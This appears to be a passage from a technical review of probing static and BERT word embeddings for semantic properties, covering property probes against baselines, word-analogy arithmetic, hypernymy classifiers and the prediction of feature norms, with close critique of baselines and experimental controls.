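| black | 42 / 89 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| made of wood | 87 / 282 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The probes do well on properties that involve action and use, and badly on yellow and red, as Sommerauer and Fokkens predicted. Logistic regression beats the baseline by 69 points for cooking (they give 60 in their discussion). The results for black and wood go against their predictions, and wood has the largest gap in the table, at 70 points.

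The difference between dangerous and yellow is smaller than it appears from the raw scores, because F1 depends heavily on the proportion of positives. Always answering "yes" scores 0.77 on the dangerous list but only 0.41 on the yellow one. The network closes about 47% of the gap between that score and a perfect 1 for dangerous, and about 39% for yellow. Logistic regression closes only about 10% for yellow, so the choice of probe also matters. The network's lead over the neighbour baseline is larger for yellow (45 points) than for dangerous (30). The rule sets no threshold for success, so yellow counts as a failure only because its absolute score looks low.

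Sommerauer and Fokkens also tested whether the baseline depends on how tightly the positive examples cluster. For each property in the original norms, they averaged the cosine similarity between all pairs of positive examples. The average was 0.15 for heavy things, which are scattered, and 0.55 for things that make music, which are mostly instruments. Across properties, the Spearman rank correlation between this average and F1 was 0.72 for the neighbour baseline, 0.52 for logistic regression and 0.59 for the network. The baseline depends more on tight clusters, but the probes also depend on them considerably, as one would expect if they partly work by recognising categories.

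The crowd-only lists are a better test because their negatives do not come mainly from remote categories. Logistic regression scored only slightly lower on them, falling from 0.88 to 0.86 for dangerous, from 0.83 to 0.82 for kills, and from 0.97 to 0.94 for found in seas. The baseline rose from 0.58 to 0.61 for dangerous and from 0.67 to 0.70 for kills, and stayed at 0.87 for found in seas. So remote negatives do not fully explain the gap between logistic regression and the baseline for these three properties. Cooking, whose gap was more than twice as large as any of theirs, had no crowd-only list.

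### Telling words

Some individual predictions seem to show that the probes use more than general similarity. Most of the dangerous things in the crowd-only list are weapons, and the baseline labelled no animals as dangerous, but the probes labelled *rhinoceros* as dangerous and *giraffe* and *zebra* as harmless. The network also correctly labelled an imitation pistol and a screwdriver as not dangerous. In the wheels list, the probes correctly labelled a sled and a skidoo as having no wheels, and a unicycle and an ambulance as having them. In the seas list, they labelled *gannet*, a seabird, as positive, although nearly all the positive examples were fish or other underwater animals.

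Other examples are less convincing because of the leave-one-out design. All the probes classified *meth*, *cocaine* and *oxycodone* as dangerous, even though they lie far from the centroid of dangerous things. But when *cocaine* was the test word, *meth* and *oxycodone* were still in the training set, labelled "dangerous". A method that copied the label of the nearest training word might well have got all three right. The centroid can't do this because it averages the three drugs with more than a hundred other things, mostly weapons. Having *imitation handgun* in the training set similarly helped the probes classify *imitation pistol*.

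*Rhinoceros* and *zebra* are better evidence, because general similarity would tend to give them the same label. But Sommerauer and Fokkens do not report how often the probes got such pairs wrong, so it is unclear whether these successes are typical.

### Chicken as animal and as food

Sommerauer and Fokkens expected a probe to detect both the animal and the food meaning in the single static vector for a word such as *chicken*, *rabbit* or *turkey*, and the centroid baseline to detect only the dominant meaning. They trained the probes on words that mean only an animal or only a food, and tested them on a list that included words with both meanings.

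Logistic regression scored 0.88 on the animal question, and the baseline scored 0.52. On the food question, every probe scored 0.36 and the baseline scored 0. The test list had 37 positives and 20 negatives for each question, so always answering "yes" would have scored 0.79. The authors found that the probes had simply assigned each word to its dominant meaning, as they had expected the baseline to do.

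*Probing for Semantic Classes* (Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues, 2019) offers one explanation. Using a much larger set of word senses annotated in Wikipedia, the paper found that a single vector generally represents a word's frequent meanings well and its rare ones poorly. *Rabbit* presumably appears in the news more often as an animal than as food.

The training data may be just as much to blame. The food examples did not include even culinary meat words such as *pork* and *beef*, and words that refer only to animals seem to have served as negatives. A probe trained on such a list would probably learn to treat signs of an animal as evidence against food, and would then reject *chicken* even if the vector contained plenty of information about cooking.

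### Why the baseline scored so low

For seven of the nine properties, the neighbour baseline did worse than always answering "yes". A cosine similarity baseline with a well-chosen cut-off should not do worse, because a low enough cut-off labels every word positive and matches the "always yes" score.

The problem is the fixed number of neighbours. The baseline picks its n words from the entire Google News vocabulary of about three million words and phrases, most of which are not in the test list. An F1 of 0.29 for cooking means that it found at most about 35 of the 142 positive words, however many negatives it misclassified. The other cooking words may still have been closer to the centroid than the negatives were, but they were not among its 1,000 nearest neighbours. The probes, by contrast, only had to separate the positive words in the list from the negative ones.

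This could also explain why cooking and wheels have different baseline scores (0.29 and 0.90) even though their positives cluster almost equally tightly, with average similarities of 0.37 and 0.38. The vocabulary may contain many more words for food than for wheeled vehicles, in which case dishes and ingredients from outside the list would fill the top 1,000.

Logistic regression outscores the baseline even on properties that are themselves categories. In the run on the original norms, the baseline scored 0.43 for "is a plant" and logistic regression 0.63. For "is a mammal", the scores were 0.69 and 0.85. The gap is similar for "has a beak", at 0.63 and 0.83. The probe's lead on beaks is no evidence that it detects more than birds, because it has a similar lead on mammals, where there is no property to find beyond the category. Under the rule, however, the beak result would count as a sign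 that the embeddings capture beaks in addition to general similarity.

The baseline also doesn't use the negative examples, which matters most when the negatives are easy. Sommerauer and Fokkens attribute the surprising result for wood (0.14 and 0.84) to category bias: many of the negatives were animals and food, so a probe could score well by learning to recognise those two categories. The baseline can't benefit in this way because its centroid is computed only from wooden things. Category bias therefore widens the gap between the methods as well as raising the probe's score. For black, the bias was in the positives, many of which were animals.

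This explanation is plausible, but the authors apply it mainly to the results that contradicted their predictions. The wheels and cooking lists used the same procedure for finding negatives. The authors acknowledge that bias could account for some of the results they had predicted, and they rely more on the results for dangerous and kills, which held up in the crowd-only lists.

### What a fair comparison needs

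The probe and the cosine baseline should use the same positive and negative examples. The cosine cut-off should be fitted to the listed words, not to the whole vocabulary. A difference-of-means rule or a cosine kNN would meet this requirement. Sommerauer and Fokkens planned to test a classifier whose only input was a word's cosine similarity to the centroid.

A neighbour baseline with access to all the labels can be very strong. *Modelling Commonsense Properties using Pre-Trained Bi-Encoders* (2022) reports results for a cosine kNN that used only the single nearest training concept, tested on the McRae norms, an older dataset of the same kind as CSLB. This baseline beat an estimate of human performance when only the test concepts were new, but it did no better than random guessing when the properties were new as well, because there were no labels to copy. *Modelling Commonsense Commonalities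 with Multi-Facet Concept Embeddings* (2024) concludes that holding out only the concepts, as leave-one-out testing does, is not an adequate test of commonsense knowledge.

Near-miss negatives are words that closely resemble the positives but lack the property. *Towards Interpretable, Data-derived Distributional Semantic Representations for Reasoning* (Sommerauer, Fokkens and Vossen, 2019) illustrates the need for them with a list for "red" that has red fruits as positives and green garden plants as negatives. A probe could separate the two groups by sweetness, use in desserts or the category of berries, and its score would not reveal which one it had used. For "can fly", *seagull* and *penguin* are a much more informative pair than *seagull* and *table*.

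One could train a probe for danger on weapons and animals, then test it on held-out categories such as drugs and diseases. If it still worked, it would be detecting something that dangerous things share across categories. A probe trained for one property can't be tested on a new property, so new categories are the nearest equivalent to the stricter test on the McRae norms. Sommerauer and Fokkens intended to separate categories this way once they had more data.

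### The second experiment

Sommerauer and colleagues, and later Sommerauer (2020) in *Why is penguin more similar to polar bear than to sea gull?*, describe the design of a new dataset, which the thesis uses. It covers 21 properties, chosen because each applies to many kinds of things, with roughly 100 to 170 words for each property. To find near misses, Sommerauer searched the 200 nearest neighbours of each property's centroid and categories that contain both positives and negatives, such as birds for "can fly". Crowd workers then judged the word-property pairs.

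The probes were again logistic regression and small networks, trained on 60% of the words and tested on the other 40%. The split was random, so no whole category was held out for testing. Sommerauer used three sets of word2vec vectors, trained on Wikipedia, the Gigaword news collection, and Google News.

Sommerauer replaced the centroid baseline with a new control task built from chains of similar words. Each chain starts from a random word in the property's list and adds its nearest neighbour, then that word's nearest neighbour, until it has as many words as the positive class. The words in the chain become the positives and the rest of the list the negatives. A probe can learn these labels from general similarity alone, so it should do better on the real property if the vectors contain something more specific. The usual control, with arbitrary labels, would be pointless here because no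 word occurs in both the training and test sets.

Seven properties beat the control in all three sets of vectors: flying, being juicy, laying eggs, being square, being used in cooking, having wheels and having wings. Nine others, including red, black, blue and green, did not beat it in any. Dangerous and yellow beat it with the Wikipedia vectors but not with the two sets trained on news. So neither passed the stricter test in the Google News vectors, where the first study had found its contrast between them. Wood also failed there, which supports the earlier suspicion of category bias.

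Passing the control is not conclusive either. Sommerauer considers the cooking and egg-laying lists among the four most at risk of misleading results, partly because overall similarity separates the positives from the negatives fairly well in both.

A score below the control is also hard to interpret. A chain of near neighbours forms a compact group, which is easy for a probe to identify, and the average control score on Google News was 0.82. A property whose words are scattered could score lower than that even if the vectors contain some information about it.

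### Words whose nearest neighbour has the opposite label

Sommerauer also looked separately at test words whose nearest training word has the opposite label. With the Wikipedia vectors, the probe for dangerous got 7 of 14 such words right. It correctly labelled *toad* as not dangerous, although its nearest training word was *snake*. With the Gigaword vectors, it got only 1 of 10 right, and labelled *toad*, *turtle* and *hoe* as dangerous. It also labelled *cure* as dangerous, presumably because its nearest training word was *malaria*.

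These counts allow a comparison that the thesis does not report. A baseline that gives each test word the label of its nearest training word gets every word in this group wrong and every other word right. Its accuracy is therefore the share of test words whose nearest training word has the same label. The baseline uses the same training and test words as the probe.

| Property | Wikipedia: nearest neighbour | Wikipedia: probe | Gigaword: nearest neighbour | Gigaword: probe |
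|---|---|---|---|---|
| dangerous | 67% | 81% | 77% | 74% |
| used in cooking | 74% | 87% | 84% | 94% |
| has wheels | 84% | 87% | 87% | 79% |
| made of wood | 81% | 76% | 70% | 73% |
| yellow | 73% | 75% | 62% | 69% |
| red | 52% | 73% | 54% | 64% |
| all 21 properties | 73% | 79% | 73% | 76% |

Across all 21 properties, the probe's lead is about 6 points with the Wikipedia vectors and 3 with the Gigaword vectors. These are differences in accuracy rather than F1, and the word lists differ, so they aren't directly comparable with the gaps in the first study. Still, nothing here is close to the 69 points for cooking or the 70 for wood.

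With the Wikipedia vectors, the probe's lead over the nearest neighbour is largest for red, a colour that failed the control in all three sets of vectors. Red things and their near misses are so thoroughly mixed that the nearest neighbour is barely better than chance, but the probe gets 73% right. The probe is far from reliable, and its exact accuracy is uncertain with 60 test words, but the result is a reason to doubt that the vectors contain nothing about colour.

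The small word lists do not explain the weak results for most properties. Sommerauer built lists of the same sizes and proportions for a property that word embeddings are known to represent well, the gender marked in words such as *actress* and *nun*. On the list matched to *dangerous*, the probe with the Wikipedia vectors correctly classified 9 of the 11 words that had an opposite-label neighbour.

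### Evidence in the training text

The thesis also examines word2vec's training text. Sommerauer collected the words that occur within two words of each example, picked out those that best distinguish positive from negative examples, and sorted them by hand. Words that name the property, such as *yellow* for yellow things, are direct evidence. Indirect evidence includes words for other things with the property and related words, such as *pilot* for things that fly.

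In the Gigaword text, indirect evidence was comparatively strong for seven of the ten properties that had beaten the control (counting gender as one of them), but for only two of the twelve that had not. Direct evidence was comparatively strong for both red and yellow, yet the probes trained on that text failed the control for both. News writers use the word *yellow* near the names of yellow things, but one recurring word seems to affect a vector too little for a probe to detect it from about a hundred examples. Things of the same kind tend to share a whole set of contexts, which affects their vectors much more.

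Sommerauer concludes that the vectors show little sign of systematically representing specific properties, and that the probes probably recognise fine-grained categories, such as flying vehicles. In the thesis, Sommerauer also treats the first study's results more cautiously, noting that the comparison with the centroid's neighbours may be too coarse to rule out that a probe succeeds by recognising such categories.

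## Word analogies and hypernyms: success explained by nearness

Static embeddings became famous largely through results about relations between words. In the best-known example, subtracting the vector for *man* from the vector for *king* and adding the vector for *woman* gives a point near *queen*. Researchers took such results as evidence that the geometry of the vectors encodes relations. Simple baselines later explained a good part of these results.

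### The vector offset and the excluded words

An analogy question asks "a is to a\* as b is to what?", and the expected answer is called b\*. If a is *man*, a\* is *woman* and b is *king*, then b\* is *queen*. The offset method adds the difference between the first two vectors to the third, and returns the word x whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result:

answer = argmax over x of cos(x, a\* − a + b)

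*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) gives an idealised example in which one coordinate separates royalty from commoners and the other separates women from men. *Man* is (−1, −1), *woman* (−1, 1), *king* (1, −1) and *queen* (1, 1). The offset from *man* to *woman* is (0, 2), and adding it to *king* gives (1, 1), which is *queen*.

When all vectors have length 1, the formula ranks words in the same order as

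cos(x, a\*) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, b)

Levy and Goldberg pointed out this equivalence in 2014. The method therefore looks for a word that is close to *woman* and *king* but not to *man*, and it may find one even if the offset from *man* to *woman* is very different from the offset from *king* to *queen*.

Most studies also exclude the input words a, a\* and b from the possible answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, found that when these words were allowed, the nearest word was b in 93% of cases and a\* in another 5%, so the usual answer to *king* − *man* + *woman* is *king*.

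A short calculation shows why. Let o₁ = a\* − a and o₂ = b\* − b be the two offsets, and let all word vectors have length 1. Then b\* scores higher than b only if

o₁ · o₂ > ½‖o₂‖²

For analogy arithmetic to work with offsets of equal length, the angle between them must be less than 60 degrees. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) likewise attributes the failure to offsets being too dissimilar. The vectors may still contain regularities, because offsets can partly share a direction and still be 60 degrees or more apart.

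Excluding the inputs can also turn a failure into a success. If the idealised example loses its gender coordinate, *king* and *queen* become the same vector, and so do *man* and *woman*. The offset is zero, so the calculation gives the vector for *king*. With *king* excluded, the method returns *queen*, although the vectors no longer contain information about gender.

### Linzen's baselines

Linzen compared the offset method with versions that drop part of the question. The tests used three sets of skip-gram word2vec embeddings that differed in how many words on either side of a word counted as its context. The questions came from the Google test set, the standard collection of analogies, covering 14 relations. Chance performance is practically zero because any word in the vocabulary can be the answer. The baseline scores in this table are the full method's score minus Linzen's reported margins.

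| Search near | 2-word context | 5-word context | 10-word context |
|---|---|---|---|
| *woman* − *man* + *king* (full offset) | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| *woman* + *king* | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| *king* alone | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The averages hide large differences between relations. With the 5-word context, the full method's accuracy ranged from 0.13 to 0.90. It did well on capitals and comparatives and badly on currencies and on adverbs formed from adjectives. For plurals, returning the nearest neighbour of the singular noun scored 0.70, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it still scored 0.45. For superlatives, such as *bad* and *worst*, the baselines did poorly, so the full method's successes there are better evidence of what the offset contributes.

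An offset that points in the wrong direction can still give the right answer. Suppose *banana* is (10, 0), *bananas* is (10, 1), and the offset taken from some other noun is (0, −1), the exact opposite of the correct one. Adding it to *banana* gives (10, −1). *Banana* is the nearest word but is excluded, so the answer is *bananas* unless some third word is closer.

A gain over *king* alone means the example pair helped, but the whole gain may come from adding a\*. Given *Athens*, *Greece* and *Baghdad*, a search near both *Greece* and *Baghdad* would favour a country associated with Baghdad, whatever the offset from *Athens* to *Greece*. The gain over *woman* + *king* is more informative because it depends on subtracting a, but subtracting *Athens* may help just by moving the search away from cities. Measured by the gain over *woman* + *king*, the vectors with the 2-word context provide the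 most evidence of consistent offsets, with a gain of 0.41, although their raw score is the lowest of the three.

Linzen also reversed the questions. If an offset leads from *Chicago* to *Illinois*, subtracting it from *Illinois* should lead back to *Chicago*. But accuracy was 0.11 lower on average for the reversed questions. On US cities it dropped from 0.69 to 0.17, perhaps because many cities share a state, but it also dropped from 0.90 to 0.53 on common capitals, where each country has only one capital. Across relations, the change in the full method's accuracy correlated at 0.72 with the change in the accuracy of the nearest-neighbour baseline, which does not use the offset.

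### Distance to the answer

*The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) repeated the analysis on a harder test set, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). It has 98,000 questions on 40 relations, 10 each from inflection, word formation, word meaning and world knowledge. With GloVe vectors, the offset method's accuracy was 26%, and 6% when the input words were allowed as answers.

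Its accuracy rose steeply with the cosine similarity between b and b\*, from 1% when the similarity was below 0.1 to 12% between 0.3 and 0.4 and 77% between 0.7 and 0.8. This trend may partly reflect the mix of relations, since the closest pairs are often forms of the same word, whose offsets may also be more regular. But Rogers and colleagues also asked for the *re-* form of *marry* ten times, each time with a different example pair. *Apply* and *reapply* led to *remarry*, while the other nine pairs led to *fiancée*, *betrothed*, *eloped*, *marries* or *marrying*. The distance from *marry* to *remarry* was the same every time, so the example offsets must have differed.

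Excluding the input words can also cause errors. In the analogy "*snow* is to *white* as *sugar* is to what?", the correct answer is *white*, which the method cannot return because it is an input word.

### Multiplying a classifier by a cosine

A failed offset does not prove that the vectors lack the information. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, replaced the question "what is to France as Tokyo is to Japan?" with "which word belongs to the same class as *Tokyo* and is closest to *France*?" They trained a logistic regression to recognise the class, here capitals, and scored each candidate x by

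P(x belongs to the target class) × cos(x, b)

The positive training examples were the answer words from the other pairs in the relation, and the negatives were the question words from those pairs plus random words. Drozd and colleagues also tried averaging the offsets of all the training pairs. That is the fairer comparison, because the classifier learns from 48 pairs on BATS while the ordinary offset uses only one. These are the accuracies with skip-gram vectors:

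| Relation type on BATS | One offset | Average offset | Classifier × cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (*follow*, *follows*) | 61% | 70% | 87% |
| Word formation (*create*, *recreate*) | 11% | 15% | 46% |
| World knowledge (*Athens*, *Greece*) | 27% | 35% | 44% |
| Word meaning (*sofa*, *couch*) | 9% | 10% | 15% |

For word formation, averaging closes little of the gap, so most of the improvement comes from the classifier. The vectors did contain information that the offset method had missed. (The classifier is not always better: with GloVe vectors on the Google set, overall accuracy fell from 80% to 74%.)

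However, the information recovered is about single words. The classifier recognises capitals, cosine similarity finds one near *France*, and nothing in the score represents the relation "capital of". This fits the small gain for word meaning, where the answers often form no class. The second words in a list of synonym pairs, for example, have no shared property.

The errors support the same conclusion. Among questions about third-person verbs, the share of answers that were the wrong form of an input word fell from 43% to zero. The share that were the right form of the wrong verb, such as *ensures* for *maintains*, rose from 7% to 18%. Nearness still matters. Rogers and colleagues found that the new method's accuracy with GloVe vectors was 2% when the similarity between b and b\* was below 0.1 and 86% when it was between 0.7 and 0.8. Its largest gains over the offset came at intermediate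 distances.

These criticisms have held up. A survey, *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), lists the dependence on nearness and the tendency to return input words as known problems with the offset method. But some networks do have consistent offsets. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) used questions such as ⟨2 1 7⟩ − ⟨3 1 0⟩ + ⟨3 5 0⟩, where the answer is ⟨2 5 7⟩, to test models trained on synthetic number sequences. The right sequence ranked first in 99.2% of cases. The candidates were all the sequences used in any question. These would include the inputs, so returning a nearby input would have counted as an error.

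### Hypernyms and the typical category word

A hypernym is a word for a more general category, as *animal* is for *cat*. Researchers trained classifiers to detect this relation from pairs of word vectors, usually combining each pair by joining the two vectors end to end or subtracting one from the other. The classifiers did well on several standard datasets.

Levy and colleagues (2015), in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, compared supervised classifiers of word pairs with the cosine similarity of the two words and with classifiers that were given only one word of each pair. They concluded that the supervised classifiers had learned which words are typical hypernyms, not how the two words are related. Such a classifier accepts both "a cat is an animal" and "a sofa is an animal" because *animal* names a category.

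For linear classifiers this follows from the algebra, which Roller and Erk (2016), in *Relations such as Hypernymy*, set out. If w is the vector of the specific word and H that of the general one, a linear classifier on the joined vectors computes

s(w, H) = p · w + q · H + c

where p and q are the two halves of its weights and c is the offset. Subtracting the vectors gives the same form with p = −q. Each word contributes to the score separately, with no term for how the two fit together. It follows that

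s(*cat*, *animal*) + s(*sofa*, *furniture*) = s(*sofa*, *animal*) + s(*cat*, *furniture*)

If the classifier accepts both true pairs, the left side is positive, so the right side must be too. The classifier therefore also accepts at least one of the false pairs, no matter how much data it is trained on.

Cosine similarity compares the two words directly, so it would probably rate *sofa* and *animal* as a poor match. But it gives the same score to "a cat is an animal" and "an animal is a cat", and it may well rate *cat* and *dog* as highly as *cat* and *animal*.

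Whether cosine similarity or a classifier does better therefore depends on the negative examples. *Hypernyms under Siege* (Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg, 2016) reports that BLESS, a common dataset, has 1,337 hypernym pairs and 3,565 pairs from the same category, such as *cat* and *dog*. Cosine similarity has trouble with the same-category pairs, while a classifier can reject them simply because *dog* is not a typical hypernym. In another dataset, LEDS, the negatives are reshuffled positive pairs, so the same words appear in both the positives and the negatives, and recognising typical hypernyms helps much less.

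A probe can thus beat cosine similarity by a wide margin using a rule based on only one of the two words. Such a gap rules out overall nearness as the explanation for the probe's score, but the probe may still be using another shortcut, as category bias allowed in the word lists for wood. A study of relations therefore needs a single-word baseline as well as a cosine baseline.

### Training and testing on different words

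Part of the problem is memorisation. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) gives the example of a training set that pairs *dog*, *cat* and *cow* with *animal* and labels each pair positive. A classifier trained on this set can label every new pair that contains *animal* as positive. *HyperLex* (2016) found that regression models gave a high score even to the claim that a plant is an animal.

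Levy and colleagues recommended a lexical split, in which no word appears in both the training and test sets. This discards every pair that has one word in the training vocabulary and the other in the test vocabulary, which can be a large part of the data. The validation set also needs its own vocabulary, because if it shares words with the training set, tuning favours the settings that memorise best.

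A lexical split prevents a classifier from memorising *animal*, but the classifier can still learn what the vectors of general words have in common. Roller and Erk found signs of this when they took the half of the weights that applies to the general word and looked for the vocabulary words closest to it. Few of these words came from the training data, so memorisation could not be the whole explanation. The closest contexts were mostly phrases that introduce examples, as in "animals such as cats". In effect, the classifier had learned that words often followed by "such as" tend to name categories.

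Roller and Erk accept that this is information about one word, and that it limits what such classifiers can do. But they argue that it is useful and generalises to new words, and that this explains why the classifiers kept doing well. They combined it with the overall similarity of the two words and a measure of whether one word's contexts include the other's, and matched or beat earlier methods on several datasets. Levy and colleagues had also proposed adding cosine similarity to the classifier, which supplies the missing comparison between the two words.

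Shwartz and colleagues found that trained classifiers generally beat untrained measures but depend heavily on the distribution of their training examples. *Hierarchical Embeddings for Hypernymy Detection and Directionality* (2017) reports vectors that capture hypernymy itself without relying on memorised hypernyms. But those vectors were trained specifically for hypernymy, so the result does not show that ordinary embeddings contain the relation.

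### Recent tests with stricter controls

Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, used a probe that avoids the algebraic problem. It scores a pair with vectors u and v by

uᵀWv

where W is a learned matrix for each relation. If W is the identity matrix and the vectors have length 1, the score is their cosine similarity. Other matrices can match different dimensions of the two words and distinguish "a cat is an animal" from its reverse. The training and test sets shared no words, not even as different forms of the same word. Cao and colleagues also subtracted the score of an identical probe trained on random vectors.

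On hypernyms, the probes' F1 score exceeded the control by only 0.12 with static fastText vectors and 0.25 with the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B. The probes were better at recognising unrelated pairs, where the margins were 0.36 and 0.46. They were worst at identifying the direction of the relation. The share of hypernym pairs that they labelled correctly in both orders exceeded the control by 0.06 for fastText and 0.18 for LLaMA.

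These low scores may be partly because the probe was hard to train. For LLaMA's 4,096 dimensions, W has about 16.8 million entries per relation. The hypernymy data contained only 3,571 distinct pairs of word meanings, though each pair occurred in many sentences.

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, report much better results for the same LLaMA model. They also kept the training and test words separate. A linear probe identified hypernyms with 0.75 accuracy at the best layer, compared with 0.20 for guessing among the five classes. Probes on two much smaller models reached 0.54 and 0.56.

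The studies differ in what the probe received. Cao and colleagues took the two words from different sentences, so the probe had to relate them itself. Diera and Scherp put both words into one short prompt, such as "A and B are connected", and averaged the model's vectors over the whole prompt. The transformer had already processed the words together, so even a linear probe could pick up a relation between them. The probe could still have relied partly on how general each word was. A probe given only one of the words would help to measure this.

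## Feature norms predicted from BERT: properties or shared neighbourhoods

Sommerauer and Fokkens trained a separate probe for each property. In property inference, a researcher instead trains one model to predict all of a word's properties from its embedding, often thousands at once. Many studies have taken good predictions as evidence that the embeddings encode the properties. In *Prediction is not Explanation*, Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) argue that the predictions recover only which words are similar to one another. Their experiments give good reason to doubt that accuracy proves a property is encoded, but they don't show that the properties are missing from the embeddings.

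### The norms and the mapping

Feature norms are datasets in which people list or rate the features of things, as in the CSLB norms. Herasimchyk and colleagues used three of them:

- The McRae norms cover 541 concrete nouns and 2,526 features, with an average of 13.4 features per noun. The value of a feature is the number of participants, out of 30, who listed it. For *car*, Chersoni, Santus and colleagues (2021), in *Decoding Word Embeddings with Brain-Based Semantic Features*, give the values 18 for "has 4 wheels" and 9 for "a vehicle".
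- The Buchanan norms cover 4,436 words, including verbs and adjectives, and 3,981 features, with an average of 15.6 per word.
- The Binder norms contain ratings of 534 words on a fixed set of dimensions, such as taste and temperature. Herasimchyk and colleagues kept 62 of the 65 dimensions.

The first two norms are sparse, meaning that most words have a value of zero for most features. Binder is dense, with a rating for every word on every dimension.

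The embeddings came from layer 0 of BERT, before any transformer layer has mixed in information from the surrounding text. They work much like static embeddings, so the results are weak evidence about BERT's later layers.

The main method was partial least squares regression (PLSR). *Feature2Vec* (2019) traces its use for this purpose to a 2015 study that mapped GloVe vectors to feature norms. PLSR compresses each embedding x into k numbers and predicts every feature from those:

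ŷ = ȳ + (x − x̄)PQ

Here x̄ and ȳ are the average embedding and the average feature values in the training data. The matrix P turns the embedding's 768 dimensions into k scores, and Q turns the scores into predictions. PLSR maximises the covariance between the scores and the features. Because all the features share these scores, the method probably favours broad differences that affect many features, such as that between animals and tools.

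Herasimchyk and colleagues set k to 25 for McRae, 80 for Buchanan and 20 for Binder. They tested each word with a model trained on the nine tenths of the data that didn't include it. A small neural network with k hidden units gave similar results.

For the sparse norms, they took the ten features with the highest predicted values and calculated F1 against the features people had listed. For the Binder norms, they used Spearman's rank correlation (ρ), apparently between the predicted and true rankings of the 62 dimensions for each word.

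| Input and target | McRae, F1 | Buchanan, F1 | Binder, ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT to the real norms | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Real norms to themselves | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| BERT to shuffled features | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Shuffled features to themselves | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| BERT to random numbers | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| BERT to norms with random taxonomic features | 0.23 | not tested | not tested |
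| BERT to word-length scores | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.71 |

### What guessing would score

Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude from the shuffled scores that PLSR can predict random features to some degree. *LLMs Explain't*, a follow-up from the same group (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026), describes the shuffled scores as nearly the same as the real ones, although 0.10 is less than half of 0.25.

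Neither paper reports what guessing would score on the shuffled features. According to the original paper, the researchers kept the number of features for each word but picked new ones at random from the whole set. If every McRae feature was equally likely to be picked, ten guesses would contain about 10 × 13.4 / 2,526 ≈ 0.05 correct features, for an F1 of about 0.005. No method could reliably do better on held-out words, because the random features would be unrelated to them. The reported score is about 20 times higher.

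The most likely explanation is that common features stayed common after the shuffle. For a word with 13.4 features, an F1 of 0.10 means that about 1.2 of the ten predictions are correct. A method could reach that score by predicting the same ten features for every word, if those features each applied to an average of 63 of the 541 nouns. This is plausible for the most common features. In *Seeing What Tastes Good*, Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) count 121 nouns for "is dangerous" in the original norms, although they merged features with similar meanings.

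PLSR makes this kind of guess when the embeddings don't help predict the features. The second term in the formula then shrinks towards zero, leaving ȳ, in which the most common features tend to have the highest values.

If this explanation is right, the shuffled score is a useful baseline for the real norms, because a fixed list of common features would score about the same on both sets of norms. It would not show that random information can be read from BERT. The real mapping gets about 2.9 of its ten predictions right, compared with 1.2 for the fixed list.

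### Rankings based on word length

The dense Binder norms have a similar problem. Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced each rating with the difference in length between the word and the name of the dimension. BERT's embeddings predicted these scores with a ρ of 0.71, almost as high as the 0.74 for the real ratings. (The paper's text gives 0.73, which its results table lists as the score for mapping the nonsense values to themselves.)

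*Taste* has 5 letters, *vision* 6 and *temperature* 11. Their lengths differ from that of *cat* by 2, 3 and 8 letters, and from that of *horse* by 0, 1 and 6, so the two words rank the dimensions in the same order. For *ambulance*, the differences are 4, 3 and 2, which reverses the order. The ranking depends only on the word's length, so words of similar length have similar rankings. A method can therefore score well by predicting a typical ranking, especially if the embedding gives some indication of the word's length.

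The real ratings may have a typical ranking too. If most words score higher for vision than for taste, a method can get that part of the ranking right for a new word without using its embedding. Herasimchyk and colleagues do not report how well the average ratings alone would score, so it is unclear how much of the 0.74 comes from BERT.

*Identifying and interpreting non-aligned human conceptual representations using language modeling* (2024) avoids this problem by following Chersoni and colleagues in scoring one dimension at a time. For example, it correlates the predicted and true temperature ratings across all the words. A model that predicted the dimension's average rating for every word would get no credit on this measure.

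### Random taxonomic features

Taxonomic features name a category that a thing belongs to. *Raven* has three in the McRae norms: bird, animal and scavenger. Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced each word's taxonomic features with random ones, so that *raven* might be labelled a fruit, a musical instrument and a building. F1 fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. They find this surprising, because embeddings are known to reflect taxonomic similarity.

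But most words have very few taxonomic features. Devereux, Tyler and colleagues (2013), in *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms*, report that nouns in the McRae norms average 12.2 features after the taxonomic ones are removed. The overall average is 13.4, which implies that about 9% of the features are taxonomic. This estimate is rough because the 12.2 average covers only 415 of the 541 nouns. *Verb vocabularies are shaped by complex meanings from the onset of development* puts the share at 13% for nouns and verbs that children learn early.

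F1 fell by 8% of its original score, about what one would expect from making 9% of the features unpredictable. The mapping lost about a quarter of a correct prediction per word, and the average word had only about 1.2 taxonomic features to lose. A raven's wings and feathers were still in the norms, so there was no reason for those predictions to get worse.

Oneata and colleagues found taxonomic features among the easiest to predict, which might suggest a somewhat larger drop. The drop may have been limited because PLSR could still guess common categories, and other correct features could replace lost ones in the top ten. Scoring the taxonomic features separately would have been a much more sensitive test.

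### Why the ceiling is so low

Herasimchyk and colleagues call the score for mapping the norms to themselves an upper bound. The input contains every feature the model has to predict, yet F1 is only 0.27 for the McRae norms. They argue that with such a low upper bound, it is impossible to tell whether a poor score reflects the embeddings or the method.

The F1 measure accounts for only a small part of this. If a word has 13.4 features and all ten predictions are correct, F1 is 20/23.4, or about 0.85.

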